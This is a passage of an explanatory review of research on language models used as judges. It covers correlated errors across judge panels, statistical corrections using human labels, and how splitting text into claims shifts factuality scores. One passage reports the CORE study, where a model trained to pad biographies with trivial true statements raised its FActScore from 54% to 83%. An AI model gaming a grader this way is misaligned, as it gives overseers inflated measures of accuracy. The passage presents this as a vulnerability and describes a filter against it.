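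But debatable items don't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better than 2.18 but still far from nine. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three inference datasets. That is roughly twice the figure for the models, although the human labels came from the same pool that defined the right answers.

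Models seem to share fewer mistakes when they judge simple facts, but their remaining mistakes still don't seem to be independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge true and false claims. One dataset contained simple claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. The models said yes too readily, so the researchers adjusted the cutoffs. After this adjustment, typically fewer than 3% of the simple claims that two models both accepted were false, compared with 8% to 37% on three datasets that required reading a passage or review. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 on the simple claims, about the same as the 0.25 average across all five datasets. The models answered without reasoning first, so these figures may not hold for judges that reason before they answer.

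Errors are more common when a false claim is a small alteration of a true one. In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), three small models from different companies judged claims based on Wikipedia, without seeing a source. Zhou and Lin corrupted half of the claims by changing a number or a name. To exclude changes too obscure to detect, they looked only at the corrupted claims that GPT-4o correctly rejected. All three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a false number, about three times the rate expected from independent judges. All three accepted only 3.1% of those with a false name, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

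Across all the corrupted claims, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, close to Kohli's 0.39. The measures differ slightly because Zhou and Lin counted only false claims that the judges accepted. Still, the similarity suggests that debatable items don't fully explain Kohli's result.

#### Checking the claims that a panel accepts

Checking a claim further only when the judges disagree, a common way to use a panel, misses every false claim that all the judges accept. Zhou and Lin instead use a sample of claims with known labels to measure how often the judges share mistakes. If the correlation between the judges' mistakes and the number of false claims they all accept are both well above what chance would produce, Zhou and Lin send every claim that the majority accepts back to the same judges with a source. They don't recheck claims that the majority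 rejects.

The table shows the results on claims that Zhou and Lin had not used to measure the risk.

| When the judges see a source | False numbers accepted | True claims accepted (number set) | False names accepted | True claims accepted (name set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| When they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| When the majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
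| Always | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

JuryProbe removed all the false acceptances and needed about half as many source checks as checking every claim. But it also rejected about two fifths of the true claims, because it didn't check the claims that the panel had rejected. If sources are easy to obtain, checking every claim is clearly better. Once the test has flagged a panel as risky, the method amounts to checking every claim the panel accepted, so the test only determines whether those checks are worth doing.

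The perfect scores come from an easy case, in which the source directly contradicted the altered detail. In a test of 190 false scientific claims, giving the judges the abstract of a published paper reduced the number that all three accepted from ten to zero, though their errors were still somewhat correlated. When a crude search program had to find the evidence, the share of false claims accepted still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. For self-contradictory claims, always showing the source raised false acceptances from 1.3% to 13.8%.

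The measurement can also go out of date. Zhou and Lin started with claims on which the panel seemed safe, then gradually replaced the false claims with other kinds of false claims. The panel's false acceptance rate rose as high as 42.9%, and only a new labelled sample could reveal the change.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

In *JuryProbe*, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, while the panel of smaller models unanimously accepted ten. This one comparison is too small to prove much, but two much larger studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

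*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the study accounted for company and, in the 349-model collection, underlying design.

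Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because a tempting wrong option would attract people as well as models. Shared errors can still have a large effect on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

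Auditing panels are more exposed to this problem than these tests suggest. In a multiple-choice vote, the right answer can win with a minority of votes if the wrong votes are split among several options. When the only verdicts are "supported" and "unsupported", every wrong vote goes to the same verdict.

Two highly accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore subtracted the agreement expected from each model's accuracy, much as Cohen's kappa subtracts chance agreement. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to other developers' models of comparable ability. The increase in similarity was only slightly larger on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. They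 warn that the trend could undermine juries of models.

A more capable panel may still make fewer shared mistakes in total. If two judges have the same error rate p, and r is the correlation between their errors, then both get a share p² + rp(1 − p) of the items wrong. This is a simplified version of the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use. Here are two imaginary pairs.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
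|---|---|---|
| Each judge's error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Items both get wrong | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Share of one judge's errors that the other gets right | 56% | 45% |

The stronger pair is wrong together less than half as often as the weaker pair, so its agreement is more trustworthy. But its second judge corrects a smaller share of the first one's mistakes, which makes that judge less useful as a check.

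Choosing judges from different companies adds only a little independence. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference when they used classifiers to read the models' internal activations instead of their verdicts. Even then, pairing models from different families changed the rate at which both accepted a false claim by less than one percentage point. Decision models may not make independent errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that they are wrong in the same places as language-model judges.

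### What panels can still do

The comparison with the best single judge is arguably unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best without labelled items. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the main set but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine judges' average accuracy on the main set was 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than a user could expect from choosing one at random.

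Panels also reduce the effect of individual judges' biases, such as self-preference. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to various models with the accuracy that people assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most erratic judge. Because a panel treats models more evenly, it is attractive for ranking them. However, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that when a panel simply averages scores, one malfunctioning judge can bias the result by any amount. They propose a more robust way to combine scores.

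Choosing judges carefully can improve a panel slightly. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges still provided only about two effective votes on Kohli's three inference datasets. They then started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the replacements were less accurate individually. They chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

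All of these choices require some items with known answers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) recommends comparing how often judges agree with each other with how often they agree with the truth before interpreting a consensus. If they agree with each other much more often than with the truth, they are probably repeating the same mistakes. The check doesn't need many items, since Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 labelled items.

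## Can a small human-labelled sample correct a judge's errors?

When several judges make the same mistakes, the number of mistakes can be estimated from human labels but not from the judges' votes. A modest number of labels may be enough to correct a judge's overall figure. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the basic arithmetic in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

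### Working back from the flags

Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the unsupported claims and a share f of the others, so the share it flags overall is

p = d × u + f × (1 − u).

Rearranging gives the true share:

u = (p − f) / (d − f).

The imaginary judge from earlier, with d = 0.80 and f = 0.10, flagged 24% of the first writer's claims and 11.4% of the better writer's. The formula gives the correct rates, 0.14 / 0.70 = 20% for the first writer and 0.014 / 0.70 = 2% for the better one. The 4-point correction carried over from the first writer failed for the better writer, but the formula works for both as long as d and f stay the same.

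The corrected estimate can be badly off if the judge's error rates on the full set of claims differ from those measured on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 24% of all claims, and the sample suggests that it catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The correction then estimates that 20% of claims are unsupported. If the false-alarm rate is really 15%, the true figure is about 14% (0.09 / 0.65).

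The formula also becomes less stable as d approaches f. An error of one point in the flag rate changes the estimate of u by 1 / (d − f) points, which is 1.4 points when the gap between d and f is 0.7 and 10 points when it is 0.1. If d equals f, the judge flags good and bad claims equally often, and the flag rate can't be used to estimate u. The gap equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy, minus one, so the best published score on LLM-AggreFact, 0.795, corresponds to a gap of 0.59, and scores of about 0.6 on ExpertQA to a gap of only about 0.2.

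### How uncertain the corrected figure is

In practice, d and f come from a labelled sample, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how much this uncertainty matters. They count correct answers instead of faulty ones, which reverses the symbols.

| Quantity | Symbol above | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | d | q₀ |
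| False-alarm rate | f | 1 − q₁ |
| Share flagged | p | 1 − p̂ |
| True share unsupported | u | 1 − θ |

Suppose the judge checks n claims, and people label a separate sample containing m₀ unsupported and m₁ supported claims. The variance of the corrected figure is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + u² × d(1 − d)/m₀ + (1 − u)² × f(1 − f)/m₁] / (d − f)².

The three terms in the brackets come from uncertainty about the flag rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Running the judge on more claims shrinks only the flag-rate term. A 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, extends about two standard deviations (twice the square root of the variance) either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate d and f, so that a small sample doesn't make the interval too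 narrow.

If the judge flags 24% of 1,000 claims and human labellers find 40 of 200 randomly chosen claims unsupported, the formula gives an estimate of 20% unsupported, plus or minus 7.4 points.

In simulations with 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained it, because they accounted for random variation in the sample but not for the judge's mistakes.

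Lee and colleagues also suggest how to divide the labelling between the two kinds of claim. The ratio of unsupported to supported claims should be about

m₀ / m₁ = p / (1 − p) × √((1 − d) / f).

For the imaginary judge, this ratio is 0.45, or about 62 unsupported and 138 supported claims out of 200. With unlimited judge verdicts, the margin is 6.4 points, compared with 7.1 for an even split. To get rough values for d and f, people first label a pilot set of about ten claims of each kind. The rule is easiest to follow with an existing pool of labelled claims, because nobody knows which claims are unsupported before checking them. A simple random sample, with 40 unsupported and 160 supported claims, does equally well in this example.

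#### Would the labels do better alone?

One could also estimate the rate of unsupported claims from the 200 labels alone, without the judge. Forty of the 200 claims were labelled unsupported, which gives an estimate of 20%, plus or minus 5.5 points. This margin is narrower than the 7.4 points from using the labels to correct the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth having. Suppose the judge is right about a share q of both supported and unsupported claims, and its verdicts are unlimited. With a large labelled sample, the corrected figure is more precise than labels alone when

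u(1 − u) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

| Claims that are unsupported | Accuracy the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 89.0% |
| 2% | 98.1% |

Evaluating a better writer therefore requires a much better judge. Lee and colleagues evaluated judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they report that none of the judges was accurate enough, although stronger ones came closer.

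### Subtracting the average error

This threshold applies to a formula that uses the labels only to estimate d and f. A random sample also shows directly how many claims are unsupported, and prediction-powered inference uses that information.

If a judge flags 22% of the human-labelled sample as unsupported but people find that only 18% is, the judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high on that sample. If the judge flags 24% of the full batch, the corrected estimate is therefore 24 − 4 = 20%.

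The tuned version, PPI++, applies only part of the judge's evidence:

estimate = people's figure for the sample + λ × (judge's figure for the batch − judge's figure for the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the batch is very large, the best λ is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported minus the share of passed claims that are unsupported. For the imaginary judge that is 67% − 5%, or about 0.61, and the estimate is 18 + 0.61 × 2 = 19.2%. For the better writer, the best λ is only 0.14, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

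Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods when the labelled claims are a random sample of the text under review. They prove that, in large samples, simple prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the error-rate formula unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method has a lower variance than the tuned version. The figures below are the 95% margins, in percentage points, that their variance formulas give for the imaginary judge with 200 labels. Those for the better writer are rough, since 200 claims would contain only about four unsupported ones.

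| Method | 20% unsupported, 1,000 verdicts | 20% unsupported, unlimited verdicts | 2% unsupported, unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Error-rate formula | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Tuned version | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

For the better writer, the two simpler corrections are much worse than ignoring the judge's verdicts, and even the tuned version gains almost nothing from using the verdicts.

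Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the simple method, and 76 to 96 with the error-rate formula, out of a possible 100. The textbook calculation gives an interval of about 24 to 26 points for the same number of labels without a judge. The judges were weak, with gaps between d and f of 0.14 to 0.46, and seem to have added little or nothing.

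The label-based approach is "often, though not always" more reliable, according to a summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for general readers. One clear exception is when the labelled sample comes from different text than the test set. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which 50% of answers were correct, and labelled samples in which between 25% and 75% were correct. Prediction-powered inference gave biased estimates whenever the two percentages differed. The error-rate formula did not, because the simulated judge had the same d and f on both sets.

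### Why the saving is often less than half

The tuned method's small gain for the better writer is an example of a general limit that Dorner and colleagues prove in two steps. They assume that each item is either right or wrong, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

The first step shows that no unbiased method can beat the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The data depend on only three unknowns: the evaluated model's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate of the accuracy can have, and it turns out to be exactly the variance of the tuned method. With unlimited verdicts, each label is then worth

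1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

In the second step, Dorner and colleagues find the largest possible ρ² when the judge's agreement with the truth, a, is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy, b. They hold a and b fixed and vary the detection rate, d. The curve for ρ² has two turning points, but ρ² is zero at one and the other would require a negative d, so the maximum must be at d = 0 or d = 1. At d = 0, ρ² is at most 1/9. At d = 1, it is at most 1/4 if a is no more than two thirds. For higher values of a, it is largest when b equals a, and its value is then 1 − 1/(2a). This rises towards 1/2 as a approaches 100%, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

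A judge close to the limit shows why the limit exists. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are unsupported, and the judge flags all of them plus an equal number of supported claims. The model and the judge are then both right 98% of the time. The judge never misses an error, but half its flags are wrong, and only human labels can show what that fraction is. Each human label used with the judge is as informative as 1.96 labels used without it, so the judge saves just under half the labelling.

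Most judges do worse. The imaginary judge is right about 89.8% of the better writer's claims, but 98% of those claims are supported, so the judge is right less often than the writer and the theorem applies. With the judge's verdicts, 200 human labels are worth about 221. For the first writer, the judge is right more often than the writer (88% against 80%), so the theorem doesn't apply, but 200 labels are still worth only about 351.

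High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A program that flagged 2% of the better writer's claims at random would agree with the truth 96% of the time and report the right average, but its flags wouldn't reduce that number.

#### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge's verdicts could at most reduce the number of human labels needed on three established tests, using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the reduction was less than half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts brought the reduction close to half for some models but never above it. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the reduction stayed below half even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

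Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the value of a label rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The value also seldom exceeded the limit of two within individual MMLU subjects, doing so in six of the 57 when Claude judged GPT-4.

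#### When the limit does not apply

The limit is looser if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it reviews. If it makes a fifth as many, each human label could in principle be worth up to ten labels used without a judge. The judge is most likely to make fewer mistakes when checking is much easier than writing, when a developer has plenty of data for training a specialised judge, or when the model under review is weak. This may sometimes be true of grounded judging, since the judge can look at a source that the writer lacked. But if 98% of a writer's claims are supported, the judge has to be right more than 98% of the time to exceed the factor-of-two limit, and current auditors are not close to that on LLM-AggreFact.

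The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as the one proposed in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). This method finds the values of u, d and f that best fit both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, while keeping d and f within ranges that the labels make plausible. If the judge flagged 32 of 40 unsupported claims and 16 of 160 supported ones, the default setting would restrict d to roughly 71–86% and f to roughly 8–13%.

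These limits keep a small sample from producing wild estimates. But if the true rates fall outside them, the estimate is biased, and adding more data does not remove the bias. The method is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce. The limits on f matter most when errors are rare. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a small mistake about f distorts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal mistake about d, because f applies to the other 98% of claims and d only to the 2%.

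In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately increased the reduction to about 23% on the first test and just over 30% on the second. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to adding about 43% more labels, which is useful but would not replace most of the labelling. Shen and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers only fixed values of d and f, not ranges taken from the same labels.

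### Error rates that do not carry over

Measuring d and f once and reusing them for every new model would save a lot of labelling, but it can make the corrected estimates badly wrong, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table gives the estimates of this lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones.

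| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse than not correcting them, and the intervals did not reveal that the difference had the wrong sign. Both judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, the gap between d and f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers. Judges favouring models from their own family can't be the main reason, since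 Mistral Large is from a different family and had nearly the same problem as Gemma 4.

A judge's error rate could differ between writers for other reasons. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, for example because their wording stays closer to the source. A new writer may make more errors of the kind the judge tends to overlook, which would change the judge's error rate even if it treated each kind of error as before.

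When errors are rare, a slightly wrong value of f can spoil the formula's estimate. In the better writer's case, the judge flags 11.4% of claims. If f is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the estimated error rate falls from 2% to 0.6%, and if f is 0.12, it is negative. Measuring f to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 labelled supported claims.

Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between d and f separately for each model, then reporting both gaps and the difference between them with confidence intervals. A small gap or a clear difference between the gaps is a warning, but the absence of both doesn't prove that a comparison is safe. On mathematics questions, the differences between the gaps were small enough to be chance, and the two models were only 0.3 points apart. Using shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence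 intervals excluded zero.

These checks need labels for every model, so reuse saves much less labelling. Once those labels exist, the tuned method usually makes better use of them. In biology, it at least got the direction of the lead right, though it overestimated the size.

### Bias that more verdicts cannot reveal

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that, without human labels, an analyst can't use a judge's comparisons between answers to separate a bias, such as one towards long answers, from real differences in quality. If the judge often chooses long answers, the analyst can't tell from those choices alone whether it is biased or the long answers are better.

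Suppose a long answer beats a short one as often as it would if it were 3 points better. It may really be 3 points better, or only 1 point better with a 2-point bonus for length. If every long answer gets the same bonus, both explanations predict the same results in every comparison. The usual statistical model still gives an estimate, but only because it assumes that length and quality are unrelated. On 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that the model fit exactly as well whatever size of length bias they assumed, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change that. The analyst can measure bias towards the first answer, however, by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

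Flag rates are ambiguous in the same way. If 20% of claims are unsupported, a judge that flags 80% of unsupported claims (d = 0.80) and 10% of supported ones (f = 0.10) will flag 24% of all claims. A judge with f = 0.24 would flag the same share in a text with no unsupported claims.

Correcting a judge's length bias by assuming that length and quality are unrelated sometimes works. Xu and colleagues had 15 judges compare 30 answers, five of which were fully correct, and made sure that the longer answers were no better on average. For five cheap judges that were fairly capable but biased, the correction raised the share of correct answers in the judge's top five by 20 to 32 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's share rose from 50% to 82%. The strongest models had little bias to correct and gained nothing. In simulations where longer answers tended to be better, the correction eventually did harm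 because it removed real differences in quality as if they were bias.

Telling which case applies requires extra information. One option is to write the same content at two lengths, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the length. Another is to have people assess a few answers and use the correction only if it brings the judge closer to their assessments. With at least ten such answers, Xu and colleagues' test never wrongly turned the correction on in 6,000 decisions, although their data can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

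### The verdict on a single claim

All these methods correct a total or an average. In the first example, the formula lowers the estimated share of unsupported claims from 24% to 20%, but it doesn't identify which flags were wrong or which unsupported claims the judge passed.

The labels show how often the judge's verdicts are right on average, as long as the text resembles the labelled sample. But every flagged claim gets the same 67% chance of being unsupported, whether it is an obvious invention or a careful paraphrase. Setting aside the doubtful ones would require reliable probabilities that differ from claim to claim. Without them, someone who needs to know whether a particular sentence is true still has to check it.

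## What happens when a wrong verdict is passed on?

Many systems act on a judge's verdicts before anybody checks them. A program may send flagged sentences back to the writer for revision, or train a model to write more of what the judge accepts. The damage from a wrong verdict depends largely on whether the next step averages many verdicts or uses each one separately.

Suppose a text contains 20 claims, and the judge has an independent 90% chance of being right about each. The chance that all 20 verdicts are right is then only 12% (0.9²⁰). The overall score is affected far less. If 16 of the claims are supported, the judge will pass 14.8 on average (0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4), for an average score of 74% instead of 80%.

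To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 verdicts right, the judge would have to be right on about 99.5% of single claims. This assumes that its mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few difficult texts, more of the other texts will have none, so the results in practice may be better than these figures.

Comparing two models, or tracking whether a chatbot has become less accurate since last month, depends on the average across verdicts. Clearing a report for publication depends on every verdict, because any false claim that passes will appear in print. Every verdict also matters under a rule that rejects a text when a single claim fails. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, such a rule would reject 88% of texts in which all 20 claims are supported.

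### Where errors enter

Some errors arise before the judge reads anything. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes a paragraph about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, that ended by saying the aircraft's success would depend on factors such as its performance in combat. VeriScore, a variant of FActScore that extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, left this sentence out. Little was lost, because the sentence is vague. But if a false claim is left out in the same way, nobody checks it and the score goes up.

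Splitting a text into claims can also alter them. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a hypothetical biography that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the model that splits the text substitutes the right date, the judge will correctly find the new claim supported, and the score won't reflect the biography's mistake. Language models may well make such substitutions, since they learned many of these facts in training.

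Replacing pronouns causes a different problem. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes a true claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, "He began his wrestling career". The rewriting step replaced "He" with Guerrera's name and a supposed real name that belongs to another wrestler, and the judge then rejected the claim. Leaving the pronoun in is no safer. The judge accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper", but rejected it once the rewritten claim named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University. *DNDSCORE* therefore gives the judge both versions and asks it to check only the short one, using the long one as context.

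The evidence may also be missing, as when a judge approved the reply about the cost of adding a storey without seeing the passage that gave the price. Splitting a claim into parts makes good retrieval more important. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps only when each part comes with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not improve results on two datasets.

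Finally, the judge's verdict may be wrong. In another example from *DNDSCORE*, the judge rejected the true claim that Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family, but accepted a longer version that called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. *DNDSCORE* presents this as a case where context helped, but the longer version was partly false, because Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

### How the score depends on the splitting

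*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a score can change when only the method of splitting a text into claims changes. The study used biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, split them in several ways, and had the same automatic judge check the resulting claims.

| Method of splitting | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score |
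|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| WiCE's instructions | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| The paper's own, finer method | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Most of the spread comes from the parser, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". The original sentences did not support 14% of the claims it produced. The parser also ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4, the reverse of the other methods' ranking.

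Switching between reasonable methods can also reverse a lead of a few points. With the finest splitting, the open model Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT by 3.9 points, but with WiCE's instructions it trailed by 0.4. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same method for both models.

Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence does not support. This would catch Flaherty's altered birth date, but it cannot recover a claim that decomposition dropped.

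Adding context changes the score even more. On the same biographies, *DNDSCORE* reports average scores ranging from 33.0% when the judge saw only short claims to 61.5% when it also saw sentences rewritten to stand alone. Replacing the short claims with their rewritten versions changed about 16% of verdicts from unsupported to supported and 3% the other way. In nearly half of the changes to "supported", the rewrite had replaced a pronoun. Many of the original rejections were probably mistakes, but the paper has no human labels to show which score is closest to the truth.

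A writer can also raise the score by padding a text with obvious facts. Suppose a biography makes ten substantial claims and five are true, for a score of 50%. Adding 20 statements such as "she is a person" raises the score to 25 out of 30, or 83%, even though the five false claims remain.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model to write this way. Its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%, and a version trained to repeat easy facts scored 78%. In another test, they replaced some of the true facts in a biography with false ones. With enough padding, the corrupted biography scored higher than the original.

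To fix this, they add a filter between decomposition and judging. It removes claims that follow from another claim or are true of almost anyone. When claims overlap, it favours the more informative ones. With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%.

### When splitting helps the judge

Splitting a sentence into claims should make each verdict easier, but more verdicts then have to be right. The imaginary judge from earlier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. If it splits a sentence into four claims and rejects the sentence when any of them fails, it will reject a fully supported sentence 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴) and a sentence with one false claim 85% of the time. Balanced accuracy for whole sentences falls from 0.85 to 0.76, unless the judge makes fewer mistakes on the simpler claims.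 To keep false alarms on whole sentences at 10%, its false-alarm rate on single claims would have to fall to 2.6%.

Hu and colleagues tested splitting on single claims from Wikipedia and on whole ChatGPT answers, using judges of different strengths. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Text and judge | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 0.548 | 0.522 | 0.563 | 0.569 |
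| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 0.800 | 0.747 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.644 | 0.579 |

The paper concludes that splitting claims generally helps weaker judges and hurts stronger ones, which have less to gain from simpler claims. The table supports this only loosely, since GPT-4o-mini gained slightly from VeriScore's splitting. The largest gain is 2.2 points, and the largest loss is 8.9. FActScore's method produced the most claims and did worst in three of the four rows.

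Hu and colleagues combined the judge's scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. One wrong verdict can therefore put an entirely sound text below the cutoff of 0.5. If three claims score 0.95 and a fourth is wrongly scored 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.17, although the ordinary average is 0.73.

Better splitting of answers into claims can recover some of the loss. When a model reviewed its own list of claims for errors and revised it, balanced accuracy with FActScore's method on the ChatGPT answers rose from 0.579 to 0.670. The same review made little difference with VeriScore's method, which had produced fewer errors to fix.

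Other studies also find no general benefit from splitting claims. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting them into two to four parts left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged while multiplying the cost. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when claims are split too little, a judge may accept a compound claim even though the evidence supports only part of it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests fitting the size of the claims to the judge, since the standard instructions for splitting may not produce the size a given judge handles best.

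### Revising on bad advice

A wrong verdict does more harm when a writer acts on it. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or keywords. A model's 1,080 responses met 84% of 1,664 requirements. A judge then reported faults in each response, the model revised it, and the program checked it again. In one condition, the judge received the response without the instruction.

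They ran the same experiment on factual questions, where this judge received the question but not the source, and on arithmetic problems, where it received only the solution.

| After one revision | Requirements met | Factual answers right | Arithmetic solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Reports from a judge lacking the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Reports from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
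| No report, told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect list of faults | 90% | 81% | 91% |

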